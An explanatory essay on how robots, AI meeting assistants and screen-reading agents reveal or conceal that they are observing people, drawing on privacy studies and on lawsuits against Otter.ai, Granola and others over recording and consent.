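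Kadem argues that a robot without sensors is better for privacy than one whose maker promises not to record, because software and company policies can change. This argument is strong, since no software update could enable a cardboard robot to film a child. Kadem also says schools could use the robot without a legal review, because laws on children's data would not apply to it.

But the robot still gives a false impression. Kadem suggests that a parent or teacher play a recorded story through a speaker inside the robot, pause it when the child's attention drifts and restart it when the child looks back. To the child, Kadem writes, "The robot appears to watch and wait," but the adult is the one watching. This seems harmless in a family, and in some ways it is no different from a puppet show. It could matter later if children who grow up with such toys learn that a robot's stare means nothing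 and then encounter a robot that records them.

Visitors can't benefit from the robot's lack of a camera unless someone tells them about it. The robot is designed to look attentive, so a guest who worries about cameras has more reason to be uneasy around it than around a plain box. This robot and Honda's together show that feeling watched is poor evidence of whether a camera is on. The cardboard eyes seem to follow everyone but record nobody, and the camera above the Honda robot's eyes keeps working when they are closed.

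### What gaze can honestly signal

A robot's gaze can accurately show what the robot is about to do and whom it is addressing. The robot's program determines both, so a designer can point the eyes at the same target as the arm or the voice. People can check the gaze because the arm soon reaches the square or the robot waits for an answer. If the gaze doesn't match what the robot does, users who know what the cue means will probably notice and trust it less, as they did in Berlin.

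A robot's gaze can reliably show that it has detected someone, but only if the detection software controls its eyes. Eyes that sweep across a room on a timer will meet people's gaze whether or not the robot has detected them. That may be charming in a toy, but a pedestrian who trusts such eyes on a vehicle could be killed. Even accurate eyes show only that the robot has detected a person, not whether it has recognized them or is saving images of them.

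A robot's gaze can't truthfully show that it isn't observing someone unless looking away stops every sensor that could detect them. A camera that moves with the head partly meets this condition, and a retracting lens comes closer, but neither stops the microphones. Designers who can't meet the condition can at least avoid falsely suggesting that the robot isn't observing, by never closing its eyes while a camera is running and by using a separate indicator for recording.

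If the delivery robot in Ines and Tom's office had eyes, it might glance at Tom as it came up behind his chair. He could reasonably conclude that it was going to steer round him. When the eyes turned back to the corridor, he would know which way it was heading, but he would be wrong to assume he could now talk freely.

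## Robots in homes and public places: showing when they watch

People often judge what a robot can sense by its shape. In a 2011 interview study by Lee and colleagues, people did not realize that a robot could see behind itself. According to *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024), the robot's humanlike shape led people to think that its camera worked like human eyes. The interviewees didn't mind the robot recording their interactions with it, as long as they knew. They worried more about being recorded accidentally as bystanders, when the robot was moving past them or was busy with someone else, and they wanted to be told about those recordings.

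Some robot sensors have no human counterpart, so people couldn't guess from a robot's face that it has them. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018) describes a model robot for an older person's home with a microphone, a laser rangefinder, and ordinary, depth and thermal cameras. It also has an ultra-wideband radio sensor, which can detect breathing or a heartbeat from several metres away, even through a wall. The researchers see one advantage in using a robot instead of sensors hidden around the house, because people have some idea where the robot is. The radio sensor removes much of that advantage, since somebody who leaves the room and shuts the door may still be within range.

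### Hiding a birthday party from a robot

In *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors*, Caine, Šabanović and Carter tested whether people protect their privacy more from a robot than from an ordinary camera. They expected a robot to remind people that something was observing them, especially if it followed them. Eighteen people aged 69 to 88 took part in a five-room house that Indiana University uses for research. The researchers randomly assigned six of them to a camera mounted near the ceiling, six to a small stationary robot with a webcam on top, and six to the same robot, which a research assistant steered by remote control so that it followed them.

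Each participant named someone who might one day care for them and imagined that this person was monitoring them through the device. They then had to prepare a surprise birthday party for that person, which gave them something harmless to hide. They phoned a guest, hung a banner, took in flowers and put on a "happy birthday" T-shirt.

Four of the six people with the camera tried to hide something, compared with one of the six in each robot group. Across the three groups, people turned their backs, spoke vaguely on the phone, moved the party to another room or covered the lens.

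The researchers call the difference between the camera and the two robots combined significant (p = 0.057), though it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The figure is also one-sided, so it covers only the chance of people hiding at least this much more from the camera. Since the researchers had predicted the opposite, a two-sided test would be fairer, and it gives about 0.11 on the same numbers. The experiment is weak evidence that people hide less from robots than from cameras. It is more useful as a reason not to assume that people will be on their guard around a robot that follows them, because five of the six people it followed hid nothing.

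The participants seemed to understand roughly what the robots did. One felt that the moving robot "was kind of following me around", and another compared the stationary one to Skype. Some assumed that the caregiver wouldn't be watching just then. Another thought the robot "wasn't at the right place" to monitor anything. That may have been fair, because the robots were low on the floor and the camera had a wider view from its corner. The experiment can't separate the effect of a robot's body from the effect of its camera's position, but the robot's movement evidently showed people where it was without convincing them that anyone was looking through it.

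Participants also rated how comfortable they would be doing various things at home, first without the device and then with it. Comfort with having sex with a partner fell by about five points in the camera group and almost as much with the stationary robot, but by only half a point with the moving one. Caine and colleagues suggest that people may have thought they could shoo the moving robot out of the room. Sending a robot out would protect them from a webcam, but not from the radio sensor on the robot that Schulz and colleagues describe.

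### Eighty-six ways to show that a sensor is off

Windl and colleagues looked for better signals in three studies. In the first, 90 people rated how much twelve imaginary home assistants would concern them. These ranged from a fixed device that could only observe to a robot that could go anywhere in the house and handle objects. Concern rose with each extra ability, and freedom of movement had a larger effect than the ability to handle objects. One person wrote that with a robot that could change floors, "there is no safe place in the house". A robot that kept to a path its owner set caused less concern than one that roamed freely, because people could leave private rooms off the route.

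In the second study, 22 people in three focus groups came up with 86 ways for a robot to show that its camera, microphone or internet connection was off. In 33 of them, the robot physically stops one of these from working, for instance by covering its lens or pulling out a cable. In the other 53, it only announces that one is off, with a light, a gesture or a sentence such as "I'm not listening now". Some participants wanted to shut the robot in a soundproof box with a lock on the outside, so that the robot couldn't open it. They pointed out that people can rely on an announcement only if they trust the company behind the robot, whereas a physical barrier works even if they don't.

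In the third study, 1,720 people rated these ideas online, about 20 people for each idea. The table shows the three that seemed to protect privacy best and the three that seemed worst.

| Best | Worst |
|---|---|
| The robot puts a cover over its camera | The robot faces the wall |
| The robot detaches its microphone | The robot covers its ears with its hands |
| The robot removes the microphone's cable | The robot parks against a pillow |

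The low score for facing the wall is hard to interpret because the paper describes the idea in two ways. In one passage the robot faces the wall to stop its camera from filming, and in another to stop audio recording. The audio version would explain the low score, since a microphone picks up speech whichever way it points, and the researchers give much the same explanation. A low score for the camera version would be more surprising, because a front camera facing a wall can't film the room.

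Most of the other ideas scored about the same. For a typical idea, the middle half of the ratings spanned about 50 points on a 100-point scale. With 20 people rating each idea, each average has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, so the exact ranking is a poor guide for choosing between two ideas in the middle.

The focus groups also noticed that the physical measures make a robot harder to use. It can't clear the table with its lens covered, and once it has cut off its camera, microphone and internet connection, it has hardly any way of receiving an order to start again. *Is it always watching?* (2025) reports interviews with 19 US users of smart home devices and AI chatbots. Their privacy concerns and expectations about social robots at home varied widely with how people would use the robot.

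The survey doesn't show whether a visitor would understand any of these signals. Participants read a one-sentence description of each signal that included its meaning, such as a robot crossing its arms to show that it is disconnected from the internet. That idea was among the ten best overall, but few visitors would connect crossed arms with the internet. Participants also imagined owning the robot, which would give them time to learn its habits.

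Another problem is that all 86 ideas show when something is turned off. A guest who sees a robot with its arms at its sides would have to know the whole system to conclude that it is online. A signal that the camera or microphone is on would be more useful to someone who has just walked in.

### A lens that retracts

A bedside robot called Nuni combines two of these ideas, turning away and covering the lens. *Ask Before It Tells* (Yoon, 2026) describes it as a prototype that watches for signs of distress, such as staggering or clutching the chest. If it detects one, it asks "Are you okay?" and sends an alert only after two questions go unanswered. The robot is a commercial camera on a motorized mount, with a paper face taped on and the lens as its pupil.

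In its privacy state, Nuni is meant to turn its head to the wall and retract its lens. Its shutter is mechanical, so people in the room could see that the robot wasn't watching without trusting a software-controlled light. Nuni's eye is its camera, so the design avoids the main objection to robots that close their eyes while still filming.

Yoon has not yet tested whether people read the movement this way. The published trials involved no users, and the robot's motors did not run. Yoon tested distress detection on 28 video clips of one actor, and tested the questions and alerts by feeding simulated events into the software.

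Nuni also uses its lid and head to express itself, and a study with users should examine whether these movements confuse people. The lid is two-thirds open during ordinary monitoring and drops to half open when the robot stands down after an answer. The robot also turns its head briefly away and back to show hesitation. It is presumably still watching at these times. Only a fully closed lid means that it has stopped, but a visitor could easily interpret a drooping lid or an averted head the same way.

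The person in bed asks for privacy by showing the robot an open palm, so the robot must be watching to see the request. The trials did not test whether it recognizes the palm. Once the lens has closed, the robot can't see another gesture, and it leaves the privacy state after a set time. Reopening the lens automatically is a sensible precaution for someone at risk of falling, but a visitor who saw it close would not know when it would reopen.

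The version Yoon evaluated doesn't use speech input, but in the original proposal the robot listened for an answer. If a later version listens, people who see its closed lens facing the wall could wrongly believe they are speaking in private.

### Whether a person is watching

People near most robots cannot tell whether somebody elsewhere is looking through the camera. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (Bhat and Zhao, 2022) describes three kinds of robot already in use.

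| Robot | What it senses | What people nearby may see or hear | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Newer models scan the rooms and draw a floor plan | Motor noise, small status lights, a beep when it is stuck | Software, with instructions from the owner |
| Delivery robot | Cameras covering all directions, ultrasonic sensors and satellite positioning | A box on wheels, sometimes with a flagpole, moving at up to walking pace or a little faster | Software, with a human operator for difficult spots |
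| Drone | Often a camera | Propeller noise | Software or a remote pilot |

People can tell from sight and sound that a robot is present, but not what it is sensing or for whom. A robot vacuum that goes quiet, for example, may have finished, become stuck or run out of power, and only a loss of power would reliably mean that its sensors were off.

A delivery robot normally steers itself, but an operator can take over when it meets an obstacle such as a steep kerb. So an operator is most likely to be watching when the robot is in difficulty, which is also when a passer-by may stop to look or help. If the robot in Ines and Tom's office got stuck beside Tom's chair, a blue lamp that meant "camera on" would look the same to him before and after an operator joined. So would a "camera on" lamp on a robotaxi whose staff could look through its cameras when it hesitated at a junction.

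People care who is operating a robot. Schulz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rueben and others in which information about the operator affected people's privacy concerns. Rose, a blind woman, told Bhat and Zhao that she would trust a friend to fly a drone near her but might worry if a stranger did. She was thinking of her safety, but who flies the drone matters at least as much for privacy.

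Other researchers have tried to limit what the operator sees. Schulz and colleagues describe experiments with filters that obscure the video and with tools for marking objects that should stay hidden from a robot's camera. A filter can't hide everything, because the operator needs enough detail to do the job. It can protect people who don't know an operator is there, but it doesn't inform them of the operator's presence.

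A signal for remote operation would be most useful on a home humanoid that staff can control from elsewhere. In the survey by Windl and colleagues, robots that could move anywhere and handle objects caused the most concern, and participants imagined them opening doors and searching through belongings. A robot doing this under a stranger's control raises different concerns from one following its own program, even if the two look identical. The 86 signals cover cameras, microphones and the internet connection, but not the presence of an operator. The closest signals show that the robot is offline, which would normally rule out a remote operator.

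A spoken announcement when an operator connects would probably work better than another coloured light, because visitors wouldn't have to learn what the colour means and blind people would hear it. Frequent announcements would annoy the owner, but guests have the most reason to want them in homes where operators connect often. The robot would need to repeat the announcement for anyone who arrived later, or at least answer truthfully when a guest asked.

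### Who gets the pictures

Bystanders also can't see where a robot's pictures go. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in TRENDnet's fixed home cameras that in 2012 let anyone watch live video from private homes, including bedrooms and nurseries, without a password. Home cameras can also record sound from further away than people expect. In a 2021 British case, a judge found that a neighbour's Ring cameras could record audio from up to 20 metres away, where few people would notice an indicator light.

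Governments may also have access. One of the Chinese apps examined in *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* had a version for townships that stored video from residents' cameras indefinitely, on servers that local governments helped to run. Officials could control the cameras in real time, and nobody could delete the footage without official approval. The cameras in these cases stay where their owners put them, but a robot with similar weaknesses or arrangements could carry its camera into rooms where few people would choose to install one.

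In principle, a guest could look up the maker's privacy policy. The 20 doorbell and camera policies that Liu and colleagues read all fully met the researchers' criteria on what the device collects and what control owners have over their data. The results for bystanders were much worse:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy acknowledge that the product may record bystanders? | 11 | 5 | 4 |
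| Does it provide a practical way to inform them and let them object? | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Liu and colleagues write that only a minority of brands mention bystanders, but their table lists eleven that clearly do. Amazon owns both Ring, whose policy acknowledges bystanders, and Blink, whose policy does not. TP-Link, which makes the camera inside Nuni, tells buyers of its Kasa cameras that they may have to inform guests, but the researchers found no mechanism in the policy to help them do so.

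The Chinese study found a similar gap in 49 apps, 36 of which could operate cameras. None explained how it handled sensitive information about bystanders, such as a visiting friend's face. An adult would need about an hour to read the average policy. Few owners will do that, and guests are even less likely to. A guest who read the policy would learn what the company might do with a recording, but not whether the robot was recording at the time.

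### Meeting a robot without seeing it

Robots' cues are mostly visual, so blind people often miss them. Bhat and Zhao interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people in 2021, six of whom had come across delivery robots on the pavement. Most of the six felt confused and anxious.

Thomas, who is blind, heard something between bursts of traffic noise in San Francisco, and then his cane touched a moving object. He reached out and felt a box, which he guessed was for deliveries. "I was confused by it," he said. "And I think it was confused by me." Ara, who has some vision, walked into a delivery robot when the sun was in her face. She worried less about being injured than about the robot breaking her cane, which would have been a bigger problem. Rose had heard of guide dogs and robots blocking each other's way because neither moved over.

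For Kat, who is also blind, whether a robot had a remote operator was partly a matter of safety. She did not know whether the robots would stop for her, and said, "I don't know if there's anybody watching them." A signal that an operator had taken over might reassure her that someone could see her, but a person who valued privacy more might learn from it that a stranger was watching.

In the interviews, participants' privacy worries were mainly about drones. They mentioned delivery robots less, even though these have cameras facing in every direction. This may be because people associate drones with filming, whereas a delivery robot feels and sounds like a box on wheels. If so, blind people may underestimate a delivery robot's cameras for much the same reason that people in the 2011 study underestimated their robot's. John, who has low vision, found it especially distressing that "somebody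 else is watching you when you can't be watching them".

All the participants wanted robots to make a distinctive sound so that they could tell when one was approaching. This would help people avoid collisions, but noise can also cause problems. John is so sensitive to sound that he can't stay at home while his robot vacuum is running. People also can't tell from a sound that only signals a robot's presence whether it is recording them.

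Thomas also wanted self-driving vehicles to recognize people who are blind, old or in a wheelchair, since they may misjudge where a vehicle is or what it is about to do. That could prevent accidents, but the vehicle would have to examine everyone it passed and infer who was disabled. Everyone on the street would have to accept more sensing, whether or not they wanted this protection. The loss of privacy would be much smaller if the software made the inference on the vehicle and discarded it at once, though pedestrians would have no way to check that it did.

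Some participants wanted explanations as well as warnings. Reena didn't know whether to treat a delivery robot like a car and wait for it to pass, and thought the rules should be common knowledge or the robot should tell her. Thomas wanted to know why a drone was there and what it was looking at. "Am I involved?" he asked. "Is this observing me?" Nina, another blind participant, suggested a phone app that would announce nearby drones and what they were trying to do. Such an app could also tell people whether a robot was recording and whether an operator was watching, but only if the companies running the robots sent out that information and kept it accurate.

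## Meeting assistants that record and transcribe

A meeting assistant has no visible body or lens, so the others on a call may learn about it from a name in the participant list, a banner, a chat message or the person who switched it on, or not at all. Whether and how they find out depends largely on where the software picks up the sound.

### Three places to pick up the sound

Some assistants join the call as an extra participant. Otter.ai's Otter Notetaker does this on Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams. Once a user has connected a calendar, the bot appears in the participant list when a meeting starts and sends the audio to Otter's servers, which transcribe it in real time.

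A recorder built into the meeting platform doesn't have to join as an extra participant, because the platform already carries everyone's audio. The host typically switches it on, and it starts once people join.

The third kind runs on one participant's computer. Granola, an AI notepad, transcribes the sound from the user's microphone and speakers. It doesn't join the call, so the meeting platform doesn't announce it to the other participants.

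The table shows what each design offers the other people on the call. The entries for Otter and Granola come largely from lawsuits against the two companies. Those lawsuits cite the companies' help pages and marketing.

| Design | What the others see | When they learn of it | Can they refuse without leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot (Otter) | A name in the participant list | When the bot joins, or earlier by email if the user has turned that on | Only by asking the host to stop it |
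| Built into the platform | Often a notice or icon, depending on the settings | Varies, and may be after recording has begun | On some tools anyone can pause or stop it, on others only the host or subscriber |
| On one person's device (Granola) | Nothing, unless the user turns on a chat message or video watermark | Possibly never | Only by asking the user, if they know about it |

According to the complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), Otter's bot asks the host for permission if the host has no Otter account, but it asks nobody else. If the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting platform, the bot may join without asking anyone. The complaint contrasts this with Read.ai, a rival that lets anyone on the call stop the recording, even without an account, so Otter's lack of a stop button for everyone is a choice rather than a limit of bots.

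According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), once a user grants access, Otter's bot joins every meeting in that person's calendar, even those the user has declined. It then emails notes to the attendees and prompts them to grant access too.

Built-in tools vary so much that people can't apply what they learn on one call to the next. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* notes that the form and timing of the notice depend on the platform and its configuration. Some features may already be on when people join. In *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs allege that Google enabled its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. A federal court in California dismissed the case in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal data that Gemini had accessed, according to Wen, a litigation lawyer.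 The court added that they could remove any future risk by disabling the feature. Account holders can do that, but other people on a call can't change a Gemini user's settings. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

Granola has advertised on its website that "Other people in the room won't know it's there," according to the lawsuit against the company. Users might compare this to taking notes by hand without announcing it, but handwritten notes are rarely word for word, and they don't pass through a company that may want to use them.

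*Jarvis* (2026) describes an experimental agent that listens to group discussions on Zoom and joins in aloud. The agent appears in the participant list under its own name, with a video tile that shows its state. Its designers treat joining the meeting after this disclosure as consent. That is reasonable among colleagues who could easily have objected, but less so for a job applicant whose only alternative is to miss the interview. The agent can also raise a hand and wait for the group to let it speak. This gives people control over when it talks, but it still has to listen the whole time to know when to raise its hand.

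Tom, sitting beside Ines, is worse off than anyone on the call because he isn't in the participant list and a chat message would appear only on Ines's screen. His voice still reaches the assistant through her microphone. Jarvis's designers assume a separate audio stream for each participant and note that people sharing a room are harder to tell apart. An assistant that relied on separate streams could easily attribute Tom's words to Ines.

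Wearable recorders create the same problem at in-person meetings. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) warns employers about staff who record covertly with AI notetakers in the form of tie clips or credit cards. People in the room have no participant list to check and no camera lens to notice. Everyone's voice reaches the same microphone, so leaving one person who objected out of the recording would also be hard.

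### The case against Otter.ai

Justin Brewer, of San Jacinto, California, sued Otter on 15 August 2025. According to the complaint, another participant's Otter bot transcribed a Zoom meeting that Brewer attended on 24 February that year. Brewer had no Otter account. He alleges that he had no reason to suspect that Otter, rather than the account holder, would obtain and keep what he said, or would use it to train its speech recognition.

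The complaint's account of the meeting doesn't state that Brewer failed to notice the bot. NPR's report, *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (Michigan Public, 2025), emphasizes secrecy, but much of Brewer's grievance is about who received the data and what they did with it. He would not have learned either of those things from a more conspicuous bot.

Brewer sued under federal and California laws on wiretapping and computer access. His other claims include intrusion on privacy and unfair competition. He wants to represent people across the United States whose conversations Otter has captured since August 2023, except account holders and the hosts who let the bot in. That could be a very large group, since Otter reports 25 million users and more than a billion meetings.

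The court combined four such suits in October 2025. The combined complaint goes further than Brewer's, alleging that Otter also takes screenshots and creates voiceprints that identify speakers from one meeting to the next, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). In a March 2026 brief, the plaintiffs alleged that Otter had recorded job interviews and medical consultations even after participants tried to disable it, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026).

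Otter mainly argues that it can't be an outsider listening in, because it only provides a service for the account holder or host, and that the plaintiffs suffered no concrete injury. Judge Eumi Lee was "not persuaded" by the injury argument at a hearing on 3 August 2026, according to Miller's *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation* (2026). Ten days later, the judge let the main claims go ahead. The table combines MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) with a fuller account, *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, by O'Connell, a consultant.

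| Claim | Ruling of 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal wiretapping law | Goes ahead |
| California wiretapping law | Core claim goes ahead |
| Illinois law on voiceprints | Goes ahead |
| Federal and state computer-access laws | Dismissed, because the plaintiffs showed no loss that these laws recognize |
| Invasion of privacy | Goes ahead only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |

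The judge has not found that Otter did any of this. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) correctly reports that the plaintiffs may proceed with their argument that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. Clifford Chance overstates the ruling by writing that the court held that Otter was one. Otter can still contest the facts, and the plaintiffs can rewrite most of the claims they lost.

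Under the ruling on invasion of privacy, plaintiffs who merely called their conversations "sensitive" failed, so people who want to sue over a private conversation have to reveal something about it in a public document.

### Whose consent counts

US federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one party to it agrees, and that party can be the person recording. California requires all-party consent, meaning that everyone in a confidential conversation must agree. If five people are on a confidential call and only Ines has agreed to the assistant, her agreement is normally enough under the federal rule, but California also requires the other four to agree.

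Ines can't give consent for the other four people by changing a setting in her account. When she ticks a box, she accepts the vendor's terms only for herself. Even under the federal rule, which doesn't require the others' consent, her agreement doesn't count as theirs. In its privacy policy, Otter tells account holders to make sure they have permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". If Ines has asked them, that may be enough, but Otter can't tell from the setting whether she has.

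A judge threw out a Californian's voiceprint suit against Meta after finding that the plaintiff had authorized the company's use of the voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). Otter can't cite a similar account agreement with Brewer, because Brewer never signed up.

The federal rule has an exception that may help people in Brewer's position. One person's consent is not enough if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. Barnes & Thornburg considered the purpose requirement a serious hurdle for the plaintiffs suing Granola, because federal appeals judges in the region require a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself. The firm published that assessment the day before the Otter ruling. According to O'Connell, the judge in that case found it plausible that the exception applied, though the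 plaintiffs still have to prove it.

California's law also raises the question of whether the vendor is a third party. People can't eavesdrop on their own conversations, so a vendor would prefer to be treated as an extension of its customer. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes two tests that courts have used. Under the first, a tool that merely extends the user, as a tape recorder does, is not a third party. Under the second, a vendor is a third party if it is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. The second test is easier for plaintiffs to meet because they can rarely see what happens on a company's servers. Baird Holm's account of the Otter case suggests that the judge relied on allegations that Otter had actually used the data.

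Companies have a financial reason to ask first. O'Connell puts damages under the California law at $5,000 per violation, so the four people Ines hadn't asked could claim a total of $20,000 for one call. The simplest precaution is to tell everyone and get a clear yes. Interviewers for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of disabled people's use of AI assistants, confirmed consent before they started recording on Zoom and again afterwards. Asking aloud takes a few seconds, and somebody like Tom, who can't see the screen, can hear the question.

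### What a recording banner leaves out

A person can agree to a recording without agreeing to what the vendor does with it. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant heard that the call "will be recorded". She alleges that SoundHound's AI voice agent answered, transcribed her words and took her card details, and that the company kept the information to improve its models. She argues that the notice didn't reveal that an outside AI company would use the call for its own purposes (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*). She may not win, but she is right about the notice, because a caller would probably assume that the recording was for the restaurant.

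A recording made for a user is also easier to undo than training done for a vendor. Ines may want a transcript to check what the supplier promised, and she can delete it once the goods arrive. Training is permanent in practice. Granola acknowledges in its privacy policy that it cannot extract data from a model after training, according to Barnes & Thornburg. On its free and business plans, it trains on anonymized meeting data unless the user opts out, and the other people on the call have no setting to do so. Even if the user opts out, Granola can't guarantee that it hasn't already used some of the data.

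Otter's policy, as quoted in the Brewer complaint, is harder to follow. The company trains its AI on audio that it has "de-identified", without explaining how, and on transcripts that may contain personal information. NPR's report describes a box that users tick to give explicit permission for training. In the quoted policy, though, that permission lets people manually review particular recordings, so Otter appears to do much of its training without that permission. In either case, the account holder is the one who ticks the box.

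Granola says it doesn't save audio, which removes the risk of someone leaking or replaying a recording. But the transcript still contains everyone's words. O'Connell points out that California's law covers learning the contents of a conversation without consent, so a company may be liable even if it never stores the audio.

A longer banner could mention training, but people already on the call would still have to accept it or leave. It would be better to keep training off unless everyone on the call has agreed to it. ZwillGen similarly advises companies whose products depend on other people's consent to obtain it themselves or to build the product so that nobody can use it without that consent.

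### Voiceprints

A voiceprint is a set of measurements that software can use to recognize a person's voice. Under Illinois's strict Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company must inform people and get a written release from them before it collects their voiceprints. It must also have a policy on how long it keeps the data. Saying "I'm recording this" at the start of a call would not meet these requirements.

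*Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, a case from December 2025, applies this law to a meeting assistant. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the plaintiffs claim that Fireflies' speaker-recognition feature created voiceprints of participants who had never consented. No court had ruled on the merits by August 2026. Similar claims against Otter have survived a motion to dismiss, which is encouraging for the *Cruz* plaintiffs but doesn't show what the Fireflies software does.

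That question may be hard to settle. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that in a separate Illinois claim against Meta, the two sides still dispute whether the company obtained a woman's voice recordings in a form that could identify her. An assistant can label speakers without recognizing anyone, for example by using each participant's separate audio stream. It needs something like a voiceprint to match today's speaker to someone who spoke in last month's meeting. Both methods can produce the same names in a transcript, so participants can't tell which one the software used.

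### Calls with doctors and dentists

Refusing to be recorded is especially hard for patients, who may have to describe their symptoms to get treatment and can't easily walk out. The Otter plaintiff whose privacy claim survived had alleged that the call was with a medical provider. The ruling suggests that courts will recognize such a call as private without much explanation. It does not establish that Otter recorded the call or that any doctor was at fault.

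A court reached a different result in a case about phone calls to Heartland Dental. An AI tool in the phone service analysed the calls, partly to generate more appointments. According to Cahoy, who defends companies in class actions, the court applied the federal wiretapping law's exception for what a provider does in the ordinary course of business. The court considered using call data to refine the AI "at minimum incidental" to the phone service.

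The two rulings are hard to reconcile on training. In the Otter case, the alleged training made the vendor look like an outsider, whereas the court in the dental case treated training as part of the vendor's job. The difference may be due to the legal claims, because the dental ruling relied on a federal exception and much of the Otter ruling concerned California law. Holland & Knight (2026) likewise found no clear rule in the early decisions on AI tools that process calls.

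### Forgetting the assistant, or talking to it

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice a meeting bot, as the Berkeley experiment did for the webcam light. The best evidence that people forget about these assistants is anecdotal.

Lindsay Waninger, a scientist at an engineering firm in New Jersey, lost her job in a remote meeting with three colleagues on 3 February 2025. The meeting assistant Fireflies was transcribing the call. After Waninger left, the others kept talking, and Fireflies later sent her a transcript that included their conversation, in which one of them hoped that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. NPR's report recounts another case, in which Otter sent an AI researcher a transcript of what investors had said after he left their Zoom meeting, and the deal collapsed.

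Both groups apparently thought they were talking in private after the other person left. The assistant was still there, but the screen could look the same after the conversation turned private. A notice at the start of a call also doesn't tell people who will receive the transcript. Clifford Chance recommends turning off automatic sharing, which would have prevented both disclosures even if no one had noticed the assistant.

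Other people are very conscious of being recorded. *I, Robot?* (2025) describes how its author, who speaks through an AI communication aid, began avoiding certain words within two weeks because the device stored them. The author went back to an old notes app to complain to a friend about a neighbour. This is one person's experience, and typing every sentence into the recording device is a constant reminder that a bot in a participant list doesn't provide.

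Being observed can also improve behaviour. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a paper on AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a study in which clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when someone was watching and 1.48 times when nobody was. The paper also cites evidence that a camera has a weaker effect than a human observer. A transcript might make managers more careful about how they dismiss people, although they might wait until the assistant was off.

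A small survey in the car industry suggests that many people would accept recording if their concerns were addressed. For *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial of automatic meeting minutes, 41 people answered whether they would agree to being recorded, and their average was 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). Twelve gave protecting personal or confidential information as a reason against recording, and four thought it would inhibit open discussion. Of the 35 who answered a further question, 33 would use such a tool if the concerns they had raised were addressed.

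But the question specified that the company would delete the recording after processing and use it for nothing else. Otter and Granola don't promise this by default, so the survey doesn't show that people would accept those products as they are. It does suggest that reusing recordings may be a bigger obstacle than making them.

Corporate lawyers have begun ejecting AI notetakers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*. They can do this because they recognize the bot and have the authority to insist, but nobody can eject software that runs on someone else's laptop.

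### Why people want a transcript

A transcript can protect the weaker party. Without one, Waninger would probably never have learned of the remark, and if she had, it would have been her word against that of three colleagues. The remark was private, but she had a strong interest in knowing about it, which is a reason not to treat every recording that people have forgotten about as a wrong against them.

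A meeting assistant frees someone from taking notes and lets people who missed a meeting catch up. Despite its warnings, Clifford Chance expects these assistants to improve efficiency significantly. It also advises companies to check transcripts and summaries for accuracy, which matters more if a court may read them later. A transcript that attributed Tom's remark about prices to Ines could do more harm than no record.

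Some people need speech turned into text to take part in a meeting at all. One person interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* relied on automatic captions during the Zoom call. The captions weren't enough on their own, so the interviewer also restated and typed out the key questions. Banning every speech-to-text tool would have shut this person out of much of the conversation.

Captions don't require anyone to keep a record, however. The software has to process each sentence, but it can discard the text once people have had time to read it. Someone who objects to a stored transcript may accept captions that disappear, as long as the call window shows which of the two is running.

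## Agents that read a computer screen

A computer-use agent can read what people wrote a minute or a year ago, if it appears on the user's screen or in an account the user has connected, whereas a meeting assistant takes in what people say during a call. The people who wrote the text are rarely with the user, so they rarely see any marker on the screen.

### How an agent looks and acts

*CAPED* (2026), a paper on privacy in agents that operate phones, describes how such an agent works. The user gives an instruction, the device takes a screenshot, and the agent chooses an action, such as tapping a button. The device carries out the action and takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. A task with 20 actions therefore produces about 20 screenshots. If the agent's model runs on a company's servers, the screenshots leave the device.

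Agents can also observe in other ways, and many combine several of them.

| Source | What the agent receives | What may come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A picture of the screen or a window | Pop-up messages, and other people's emails in a list |
| Page code | The text and structure of a web page | Information that the page doesn't display |
| Accessibility data | Descriptions of windows, buttons and text that apps provide for screen readers | Text from parts of the app that the task doesn't involve |
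| Connected account | Emails, calendar entries or files, directly from the service | Messages that the user has never opened |

A user can check what a screenshot contains by looking at the screen, but the other sources are harder to check. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PrivWeb* that an agent reading a page's code can find personal information that its user can't see.

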